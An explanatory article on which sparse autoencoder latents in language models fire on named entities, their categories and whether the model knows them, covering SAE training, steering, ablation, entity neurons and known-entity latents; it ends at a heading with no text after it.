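# Which sparse dictionary latents fire on a named subject: entity, category and attribute latents

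## Subject tokens, sparse dictionaries and three kinds of latent

A large language model turns each piece of text it reads into a long vector of numbers, its activations, and revises that vector layer by layer before it predicts the next word. The individual numbers mean little on their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a much simpler network that researchers train to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary. Each unit in the dictionary is a latent. Any one latent is inactive on nearly all text, so people can often work out what it responds to by reading the passages where it is active, or "fires". The latents that fire on the name of a person, place or thing give a partial description of the model's state at that point in the text.

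Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published one such description. They worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and trained a dictionary of about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents, strongest first, respond to:

1. the Golden Gate Bridge itself
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
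3. words in phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, again across languages (the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke" is one example)
5. names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

The latent for the bridge is an entity latent, which fires strongly on one specific person, place or thing. The landmark latent is a category latent, which fires on many entities of one kind.

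An attribute latent stands for one property of the subject, such as its country or profession. The list above has none, but Templeton and colleagues found two when they gave the model a photograph of the bridge instead of its name. They discarded latents that also fired on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Two of the top four that remained fire on descriptions of places in San Francisco and on the city's phone numbers. Whether a latent counts as an attribute latent depends on the subject. A San Francisco latent is an entity latent when the text names the city, but an attribute latent when the text names a bridge in the city.

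The other latents on the list respond to wording. A latent for the word "bridge" can fire without any particular bridge being named, and one for "Golden Gate" could also fire on the park of that name. The latent for "Bridge" in proper names is harder to classify because it picks out entities of one kind. But its description ties it to the word, and it is unclear whether it would fire on the Rialto, a bridge whose name lacks the word, so it is safer to count it as word-level. Word-level latents are weak evidence about the subject because they would presumably also fire on the name of an invented bridge.

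### Why researchers read the last token of a name

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes four tokens: "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". A sentence's subject tokens are the tokens of the name it is about. "The subject token" normally means the last of these, here "nea".

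Each token has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$,

$$\mathbf{r}_{\ell}(i) = \mathbf{r}_{\ell-1}(i) + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(i) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(i)$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the residual stream, $\mathrm{Attn}$ the output of the layer's attention part and $\mathrm{MLP}$ the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP works on one token at a time. In the models at issue here, attention can only look back, so at "Golden" nothing yet distinguishes the bridge from the park. The last subject token is the only one that can draw on the whole name.

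Geva and colleagues checked that information about the subject does collect at its last token. In two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, they converted the vector at a given position into its 50 highest-scoring vocabulary items, then measured what share of them appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50% at the last subject token, but stayed well below that at the first subject token, the token after the name and the end of the prompt.

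Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, followed the process more closely in Pythia 2.8B, using 1,500 athletes and the sports they play. The first two attention layers assemble the parts of the name on its final token, and the next few MLP layers turn the result into a representation of the athlete. In a companion post, the same Google DeepMind team could read the correct sport off the final name token with about 90% accuracy by layer 6. Accuracy fell only a little when the model saw the name with no sentence around it. Much of what the model retrieves about a subject therefore depends on the name alone, which makes it easier to study latents on names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found the same early merging of the name in two Gemma 2 models.

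Reading the last token is now common practice. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) adopts it based on earlier work. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) use it in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* to look for single neurons that respond consistently to one entity. In the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of 200 well-known entities. Although these are the model's own neurons rather than dictionary latents, the result again places name recognition in the early layers.

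The practice has limits. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tried to get models to write out a full name from the last token's vector alone. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. One of them, Phi-2, improved from 64% to 93% when it was also given the original sentence, and Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token does not in general store the whole name. However, reproducing a name exactly is a stricter test than identifying the entity, and many of the wrong answers were close in meaning to the right one. Names are also a special case, since the same method reproduced 9% of random three-token sequences.

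A second limit applies to single-token names, such as "France". *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that with such subjects, the token just after the name has more influence on the answer. One possible reason is that a single-token name gives the model too few positions to accumulate facts in. A reading taken only at "France" may therefore miss part of what the model retrieves about the country.

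### How a sparse autoencoder produces the list

The case for SAEs rests on the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and using only a few at once. If that is right, a dictionary needs more directions than the vector has entries, and few of them should be active at once. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

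Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activation vector at one token. The encoder gives each latent $i$ an activation:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The product $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$ measures how well the vector matches the pattern $\mathbf{w}_i$, and the bias $b_i$ shifts the result. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent with too weak a match stays silent. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents, each in proportion to its activation:

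$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

At "Bridge", $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is thus a fixed offset, plus some amount of the Golden Gate Bridge direction, plus some amount of the direction for the word "bridge", and so on down the list. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2$$

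The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which keeps the list of active latents short, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise lower it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match. Templeton and colleagues used this version. The loss has no term for bridges, landmarks or any other meaning. People or other language models label each latent afterwards, using the texts on which it fires.

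Later SAEs often replace the plain ReLU rule:

- TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain.
- BatchTopK selects the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so that one token can have more active latents than another.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, below which its activation is zero and above which it passes through unchanged.

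A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses the activations at one layer to construct the output of a later layer instead of reconstructing its own input.

Dictionaries differ in size and in L0. Size is the number of latents available, which limits how many distinct things can have their own latent. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. A designer can change one while holding the other roughly steady. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and each averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token. The five latents on "Bridge" are therefore the top of a list of active latents that may run to a few hundred.

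A dictionary's nominal size can overstate how many of its latents are in use. In the largest of these dictionaries, about 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves around 12 million in use. Each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and a list of its active latents omits whatever is in the unexplained remainder.

Dictionary size and sparsity also affect which latents fire on a given name. In splitting, a larger dictionary has several more specific latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. In absorption, a general latent does not fire in particular cases because a more specific latent that fires there includes the general latent's direction.

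### Probes, ablation and steering

A linear probe reads off one chosen property by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector. Researchers usually fit the weights to labelled examples, such as athletes sorted by sport. They have to choose the property in advance, whereas an SAE is trained without specifying any properties. For a property already chosen, a probe is hard to beat. Peng and colleagues describe a comparison by Kantamneni and others on 113 classification tasks, including whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE latents did not outperform classifiers that used the model's own activations. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction holds less information than the original vector. A probe may therefore find a property at a name where no active latent represents it.

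Probes and lists of latents show what is present, but researchers have to intervene on a latent to learn whether it affects the output. In ablation, they set its activation to zero at a token, run the rest of the model, and measure the change in the prediction. Templeton and colleagues did this for every active latent on two prompts and found a correlation of only about 0.12 between how strongly a latent fired and how much ablating it changed the prediction. Two prompts are a small sample, but the result is reason enough not to read the "Bridge" list as a ranking of importance.

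Steering raises the activation instead, or forces it to some other chosen value. In its simplest form it adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Templeton and colleagues set the latent to a fixed value at every token and add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that only that latent changes. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the highest activation seen in the SAE's training data, and found that interesting effects usually required going beyond the observed range. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one repeated token. Ferrando and colleagues chose a steering strength of about twice the length of the residual-stream vector. Steering is good evidence of what a direction can do to the output, but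 weaker evidence of what the latent does on an ordinary mention of the name, where its activation is far smaller. Ablation is a better test of the latent's ordinary effect.

### The difference between a latent and a feature

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines a latent as a learned encoder–decoder component, and a feature as a property of the model's representations or behaviour that a latent may capture. Latents exist by construction as parts of the SAE, but researchers have to argue that a feature exists in the language model.

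Much of the literature doesn't distinguish latents from features. Bricken and colleagues, and later Templeton and colleagues, call every latent a feature, and the established term for the splitting of latents is "feature splitting". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reserves "latent" in its glossary for the SAE's units, to distinguish them from features of the data.

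Features are also hard to define. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considers three working definitions: any function of the input, a property that people can interpret, and a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. It tentatively favours the last. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

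A latent has an encoder, which determines when it fires, and a decoder, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, even when the reconstruction is perfect, two latents can share the same decoder direction and never fire together, or have unrelated decoder directions and always fire in proportion to each other. Finding the direction for "landmark" in a dictionary is therefore not enough to predict which landmarks the latent will fire on.

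It is difficult to measure how often latents match features in a real model, because nobody has a list of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0. When some directions were common and most were rare, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions the SAEs recovered were the most frequent ones.

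These directions were random and independent, unlike the properties of real entities, so the percentages do not carry over to language models. The bias towards frequent directions still matters for studying names, because most people and places are rare in text. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models while holding parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on how interpretable their latents were (0.87 against 0.90). A clear label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is therefore not enough to show that the model itself has a single feature for the bridge.

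## Latents for one specific entity

A latent that fires on "Golden Gate Bridge" might stand for the bridge, but it might also stand for the words in the name or for the sights of San Francisco in general. Four tests help to tell these apart:

- Specificity: when the latent fires, the text refers to the entity.
- Sensitivity: when the text refers to the entity, the latent fires.
- Surface form: the latent fires on the entity under any spelling, nickname or language, and stays silent on unrelated words that look similar.
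- Effect on the output: changing the latent's activation changes what the model writes about the entity.

The first two are conditional probabilities. For a latent with activation $f_i$, an entity $e$ and a threshold $t \ge 0$,

$$\text{specificity}(t) = P(\text{text refers to } e \mid f_i > t)$$

$$\text{sensitivity}(t) = P(f_i > t \mid \text{text refers to } e)$$

Specificity and sensitivity here correspond to the precision and recall of a classifier. With $t = 0$, even the weakest firing counts. Raising the threshold can only lower sensitivity, and it usually raises specificity, so a latent can look good on one test at the expense of the other.

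### Tests of the Golden Gate Bridge latent

Templeton and colleagues ran the best-known tests of an entity latent in 2024, on Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the Golden Gate Bridge latent partly because its meaning looked simple, so it probably matches its label more closely than most latents do.

To measure specificity, they took about 1,000 of the latent's activations from the SAE's training data. A second model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how well the latent's description fitted the text each time:

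| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or relates to a part of the passage away from the token where the latent fires |
| 2 | It is loosely related to that token, or relates to the text nearby |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the text on which the latent fires |

The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge and scored highly. Scores fell as activations got weaker. At low strengths, the latent also fired on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

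Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Activation strength might reflect how likely the text is to be about the bridge, or how closely its subject resembles the bridge. The SAE might also fail to separate neighbouring directions, or the label might be slightly wrong. We can't tell from the scores alone which of these is right.

Sensitivity was harder to measure, because it requires a fair sample of text about the bridge, including text on which the latent fails to fire. Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check, giving the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent on each sentence. These are easy cases compared with a passing mention in a novel, because the first sentence of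 an encyclopedia article names and describes its subject.

The same check is good evidence that the latent does not merely detect the string "Golden Gate", since it fires on the Chinese name, which shares no letters with the English one. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, even though Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionary only on text.

To test the latent's effect on the output, they clamped it to ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent had been inactive in that conversation, so the result is evidence separate from the passages used to label it. But steering this far above the normal range is weak evidence of what the latent does when a text mentions the bridge in an ordinary way.

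### Latents for people and countries

Templeton and colleagues also found latents for many famous people, including Albert Einstein, Margaret Thatcher and Rosalind Franklin, and for countries such as Rwanda and Iceland. The published evidence for these latents is thinner than for the bridge latent, because it consists mainly of the passages that activate them most. Larger dictionaries have latents for rarer entities. Even an Einstein latent may combine several more general parts.

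The person and country latents fire on descriptions as well as names. One of the top passages for the latent for the aviator Amelia Earhart is about a disappearance during an attempt to fly round the world in 1937. A top passage for the Thatcher latent is a memory of watching her enter Downing Street.

These examples are short extracts from longer texts, and the name may have come earlier. In one passage for Franklin, the words "her X-ray image" follow a web link that contains her name. Attention can carry information from the name to later tokens, so the latent may be tracking a person the text has already named. It would still detect more than a string of letters, but the examples are weaker evidence that it would fire on a description in a text that never names the person.

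### Entity latents in public dictionaries

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tests latents from Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 latents per layer for the open model Llama 3.1 8B. One latent in layer 18 has an automatically generated label that refers to the word "Morocco" and related concepts. But it also fires on "morsel" and "morals", and steering it affects words that contain "mor" in general. It appears to be a latent for a few letters, which a test on "Morocco" alone would not have shown.

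A latent for coffee in the same layer did better. It fires on German and Japanese text about coffee as well as English. Ronge and colleagues also used the 0-to-3 rubric in reverse, writing sentences to fit each score and then measuring how strongly the latent fired on them. Both the maximum and the average activation rose with each increase in score. Coffee is not a named entity, but the same procedure would work for one. Unlike the original procedure, which starts from text on which the latent fires, it can be used to find relevant sentences that the latent misses.

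Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and do not claim they are representative. Every latent they checked that responds to "cappuccino" fires only on the fragment "app". If some names behave the same way, a latent could respond reliably to an entity and still be missing from the list of latents that fire on the last token of its name.

Two other recent examples are suggestive but less thoroughly tested:

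- *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a layer-3 latent that behaves like a detector for Rhode Island. It fires on the "island" part of the name, but also on function words and general concepts, so its specificity is doubtful.
- *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists a latent for the punk band the Ramones and its members, in a dictionary of 12,288 latents. This dictionary decomposes a vector for a whole sentence, so nothing ties the latent to the token where the band's name ends.

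Sensitivity has also become easier to measure. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 passages that a latent fires on and had a language model write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages it fires on. This method doesn't use the latent's label, so a bad label cannot lower the score.

They applied it to Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. In a dictionary of about a million latents, they tested 1,347 that also scored very well on an automated measure of interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages doesn't explain these failures. Human judges looked at 62 passages on which a latent had failed to fire and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the original examples, compared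 with 83% of passages that did activate the latent.

Sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. This is a problem for studying entities, because most entity latents appear in large dictionaries. However, Tian and colleagues had to leave out any latent that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, or about once in 130,000. Most people and places appear in text much less often than that, so the sensitivity of their latents remains largely unmeasured.

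### The objection to naming latents after their strongest examples

Researchers usually label a latent by reading the passages where it fires most strongly. Critics of the Golden Gate Bridge results argued that strong activations are a small minority and that, by the rubric's scores, this latent's typical activation has nothing to do with the bridge. In their view, the label describes an extreme case.

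The problem is partly one of base rates. Suppose one token in a million refers to the bridge and the latent fires on every such token. If it also fires on one in 100,000 of the other tokens, only about 9% of its activations are on the bridge. A latent for a rare entity therefore needs an extremely low rate of stray firing for most of its activations to be on that entity.

Templeton and colleagues reply that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour, and that setting very weak activations to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. The structure of an SAE supports the first point for a single latent. The latent contributes $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$ to the reconstruction, so an activation 20 times as strong makes a contribution 20 times as large. In the example above, if the latent fires 20 times as strongly on the bridge as elsewhere,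 the bridge accounts for about two thirds of its total activation, although it makes up only 9% of the cases.

This defence applies only when comparing strong and weak activations of the same latent. Across different latents, the more active one does not always have the larger effect. In one of Templeton and colleagues' examples, the model had to say how a man who wants to be alone feels. Two of the most active latents responded to the words "be" and "alone", but ablation showed that a less active latent for sadness had a larger effect on the answer "sad". Weak activations might also add up if many latents fire weakly at once. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is therefore reasonable for a strong activation, but a weak one on some other token should not count as evidence that the model is representing the bridge there.

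Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, raise the related objection that researchers usually check a label by steering at one typical strength, although other strengths can produce different results. They studied a latent in the small model Qwen3-1.7B whose top examples were disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. At a moderate positive strength, the model instead adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though the text was fully coherent in only a minority of samples. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared altogether. The result was cleaner for a similar latent in Gemma 2 2B, where negative steering replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we" voice and the text stayed coherent.

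It is unclear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 latents most characteristic of Qwen3-1.7B's philosophical answers to introspective questions, including the disclaimer latent. They found no other coherent cases, mostly because the strengths that changed the text's style also made it incoherent. None of their main examples was an entity latent. Their argument still applies to the Golden Gate Bridge test, since one experiment at ten times the maximum cannot show what the direction does at two or five times.

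### Single neurons that respond to one entity

If single neurons already represented entities, SAEs would not be needed to find those representations. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of latents from their smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. Neurons were also harder to interpret, typically firing in several unrelated contexts. But a random sample of latents is weak evidence about entity latents, which could be among the exceptions.

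Yona and colleagues looked for such exceptions. They call a neuron that responds to one entity an "entity cell", after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. They searched seven models for entity cells for 200 popular entities, including people, places, films and bands.

For each entity they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They first standardised each activation, by subtracting the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts and dividing by its standard deviation there. If $z(x_k)$ is a neuron's standardised activation on prompt $x_k$, its stability score is

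$$S = \frac{\left(\mathrm{mean}_k\, z(x_k)\right)^2}{\mathrm{SD}_k\, z(x_k) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The score is high for a neuron whose response is both unusually large and nearly the same in every prompt about the entity. The top-scoring neuron becomes the candidate cell. These are the neurons that turned up almost entirely in the first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B.

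The formula doesn't account for other entities, so a neuron that responded equally to every American president could top the ranking for each of them. Showing that a neuron is specific to one entity requires other tests, and Yona and colleagues ran two.

The first was a strong form of ablation. They multiplied the cell's activation by a negative number, rather than setting it to zero, which pushes the model in the opposite direction. With a multiplier of −3 on Barack Obama's cell, the model's normalised recall of facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Across all 200 entities, 131 cells passed, meaning that suppressing each one caused a substantial loss for its entity without destabilising the model.

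In the second test, injection, Yona and colleagues took questions such as who someone's spouse is, replaced the name with "X", and set the vector at "X" to an average over many entities. They then switched on one entity's cell. In 63.3% of cases, the beginning of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens, compared with 1.8% for either the average vector alone or a different entity's cell. One neuron was usually enough, since using the top five helped with only one more entity out of 79.

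The cells were also fairly robust to changes in how a name was written. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" had the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts.

The 63.3% covers only the 109 of 262 questions that the model could already answer with the name present. The researchers also chose the injection strength separately for each entity, from nine values between 1 and 200, which probably inflates the result compared with using one fixed strength. They used only two prompts per entity to find the neurons, so the measure of stability is noisy. All 200 entities are popular, so the results don't show that an obscure village has its own neuron.

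The results were also weaker in other families of models:

| Model | Cells that pass ablation, out of 200 | Of those, cells that pass injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Injection has a high success rate in OLMo, but suppressing a cell also harmed recall of the control entity, so OLMo's cells seem less specific. The pattern was more consistent within the Qwen family. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities.

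In at least one model, therefore, a single neuron can give access to an entity, but this is not a general rule. An SAE has a practical advantage where no such neuron exists, because a latent's direction can combine the outputs of many neurons.

### When two entities share a name

"Obama" can refer to Barack or Michelle Obama, and "Georgia" to a country or an American state. A latent that fires equally on both meanings of a name is a latent for the word. An entity latent should fire on only one meaning, which is possible only if the model's activations differ between the two.

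*On Entity Identification in Language Models* tested whether mentions of the same entity cluster together in a model's activations, without using an SAE. For each entity, the researchers averaged the vectors of its mentions and defined a region around that average. They measured what share of the mentions in the region belonged to the entity and what share of the entity's mentions fell inside it, which correspond to specificity and sensitivity. For ambiguous names in Llama-2 7B, the combined score rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8. Mentions of the two Georgias overlapped at layer 0 but were clearly separated by layer 8.

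A dictionary trained on layer 8 or soon after could therefore have a separate latent for each Georgia, although the study doesn't show that any dictionary does. The researchers also made the two easier to distinguish by giving the model each sentence twice and reading the name on its second appearance, when the model had already seen the whole sentence. In ordinary text, "Georgia" may be the first word, in which case no latent in any dictionary can distinguish the country from the state at that token.

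The entity cells handle shared words less well. In Yona and colleagues' list for Qwen2.5-7B, three pairs of entities have the same top neuron:

- Japan and the Empire of Japan
- Troy and Helen of Troy
- Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid.

Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers took their reading at that word. The neurons for these entities may partly respond to that word. Mexico and New Mexico have different top neurons, though, so this isn't always the case.

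The Madrid neuron passed the ablation test for both the city and the club. It is hard to see how one neuron could be specific to each of them, so the test probably compared each with unrelated entities rather than with the other. The list also includes "Peter", "Paul" and "David", each of which could refer to many people in a prompt such as "The origin of Peter". For a latent or neuron labelled with a person's name, the most informative control is another person with the same name.

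### When the text describes an entity without naming it

An unfamiliar alias is a mild version of this problem. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* found that models group different names for one entity less reliably than they separate entities that share a name, though the data differ, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. The best layers of the five models scored 0.66 to 0.8 at grouping names. All the models did worse when the names looked very different. For the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5.

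A description without a name is even harder because it has no subject token to read. "The bridge that spans the entrance to San Francisco Bay" identifies the Golden Gate Bridge only at the end. The latent may fire there, earlier, or only when the model is about to answer, so researchers have to check every token.

The Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to pictures of the bridge, which is the clearest evidence that an entity latent can fire without the name. The person and country latents also suggest this, but in those cases a name may have appeared earlier in the text.

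A second doubt is that a latent that fires on a description of an entity may be responding to the topic rather than to the entity. Ronge and colleagues tested one coffee latent that fires on "Africa" in a phrase about coffee from Africa, but not in one about zebras from Africa. "Africa" does not describe coffee, so the latent is sensitive to the surrounding subject. A Golden Gate Bridge latent could likewise respond to any discussion of San Francisco and bridges.

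A pair of closely matched descriptions would help separate the two explanations. If a latent fired strongly on "the bridge that spans the entrance to San Francisco Bay" (the Golden Gate Bridge) but not on "the bridge from San Francisco to Oakland" (the Bay Bridge), topic alone could not explain it. This test would probably work best in the middle layers. Early layers can detect a familiar name from its tokens, but the model may need several more layers to identify a bridge from a description.

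## Latents for an entity's category and for whether the model knows it

Some latents fire on many different names. Category latents respond to what kind of thing the subject is, while known-entity and unknown-entity latents respond to whether the model can recall facts about it. A model can identify a subject's category without being able to recall any facts about it. For example, it can classify "the Glorpnax Tower" as a tower even though the name is invented.

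### What a category latent responds to

The clearest published example of a category latent is the monuments latent, which Templeton and colleagues found in their dictionary of about a million latents. It fires on text about famous sights such as the Sistine Chapel, the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and on pictures of such places. Its strong activations closely matched its label on the 0-to-3 rubric used for the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

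These four names share too little wording for the latent to be detecting one word. But it could still be responding to any of the following:

- Membership: the thing is a monument.
- Typical context: the passage is about sightseeing.
- Nearby words: the text has just used a word such as "visit" or "tickets".

The rubric can't separate these three explanations, because a travel article about the Eiffel Tower fits all of them. The pictures are evidence against the explanation based on nearby words, but photographs of landmarks are also typical of tourism. A better test would use mismatched texts, such as a passage about metal fatigue in the Eiffel Tower and a travel guide's description of an ordinary warehouse. A latent for membership should fire on the passage about metal fatigue, and a latent for context should fire on the warehouse description.

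Another latent in the same dictionary has a label that may mislead. Templeton and colleagues call it "transit infrastructure" because it fires on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges. It can fire without a named entity, and one of its top passages is about an unnamed bridge that every train line has to cross. It also fires on wormholes and, weakly, on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. "Something that things pass through" would cover all of these cases, so the latent may track a role that objects play in the text. When they clamped it to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have, a result that either label would predict.

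Attention only covers the current and earlier tokens, so researchers can rule out nearby words as the reason a latent fires by putting the name at the start of the text. The name itself may still reveal the category if it contains a word like "Chapel" or "Tower".

Many experiments state the category just before the name, as in "the player LeBron James" or "the movie 12 Angry Men". If a latent for athletes fires on "James" there, it may be responding to "player". Even a latent that does track membership in a category can fail to fire on particular members.

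### Sorting entities into known and unknown

Ferrando and colleagues looked for latents that fire according to what the model can recall. They took four types of entity from Wikidata, a free database of structured facts:

| Type | Number of entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
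| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, publication year, genre |

They then proceeded as follows:

1. They prompted Gemma 2 2B and 9B to supply each attribute, and accepted answers that approximately matched the database.
2. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. They discarded entities with exactly one right answer.
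3. They used half of the entities to find latents and kept the rest for validation and testing.
4. They ran the model on prompts containing each name, took the residual stream at the name's last token, and recorded which latents fired in Gemma Scope's dictionary for each layer.

The labels are imperfect, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. A model may guess a city's country from the sound of its name, or know a song well but not the attributes in the database. Films have six attributes and players have only three, so lucky guesses are more likely to make a film "known". Discarding the borderline cases probably makes known and unknown entities look more distinct than they would in ordinary text.

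*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting an entity as recognised only if the model states at least one specific, true fact that it could not have guessed or worked out from the question. Naming the right country for a city would often not meet this standard. A search that used it to label entities might pick out different latents.

### The separation score and the search for a general latent

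For each latent $j$, let $p_j^{\text{known}}$ be the share of known entities on which it fires, and $p_j^{\text{unknown}}$ the share of unknown ones. The separation score is the difference:

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = p_j^{\text{known}} - p_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

A latent that fired on 80% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7. Any activation above zero counts as firing, so the score doesn't depend on how strong the activation is. To find latents for unknown entities, Ferrando and colleagues subtracted the known fraction from the unknown one.

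A latent could score well on basketball players and be useless for songs. To find one that works for every type $t$, they computed a separate score for each type and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest:

$$j^{*} = \arg\max_j \; \min_t \; s_{j,t}^{\text{known}}$$

A latent that scores 0.6 on all four entity types ranks above one that scores 0.9 on three and 0.1 on the fourth, because the ranking uses each latent's lowest score. The search covered every layer and excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens, since those would not be specific to names.

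In Gemma 2 2B, the scores of the best latents rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. Latents that worked across all four types were concentrated in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues found similar patterns in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The two latents that ranked first in the overall search in the 2B model come from slightly later layers. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), which audits them in the model's chat version, lists the known-entity latent at layer 13 and the unknown-entity latent at layer 15.

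As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues tried the winning latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Share of the songs on which | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the known-entity latent fires | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| the unknown-entity latent fires | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The differences are in the expected direction, but the latents are far from a complete classifier. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the new titles activated neither latent. An inactive known-entity latent is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't know a title than an active unknown-entity latent. Some titles may also have appeared in the training data as the names of older songs or as ordinary phrases.

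### "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine"

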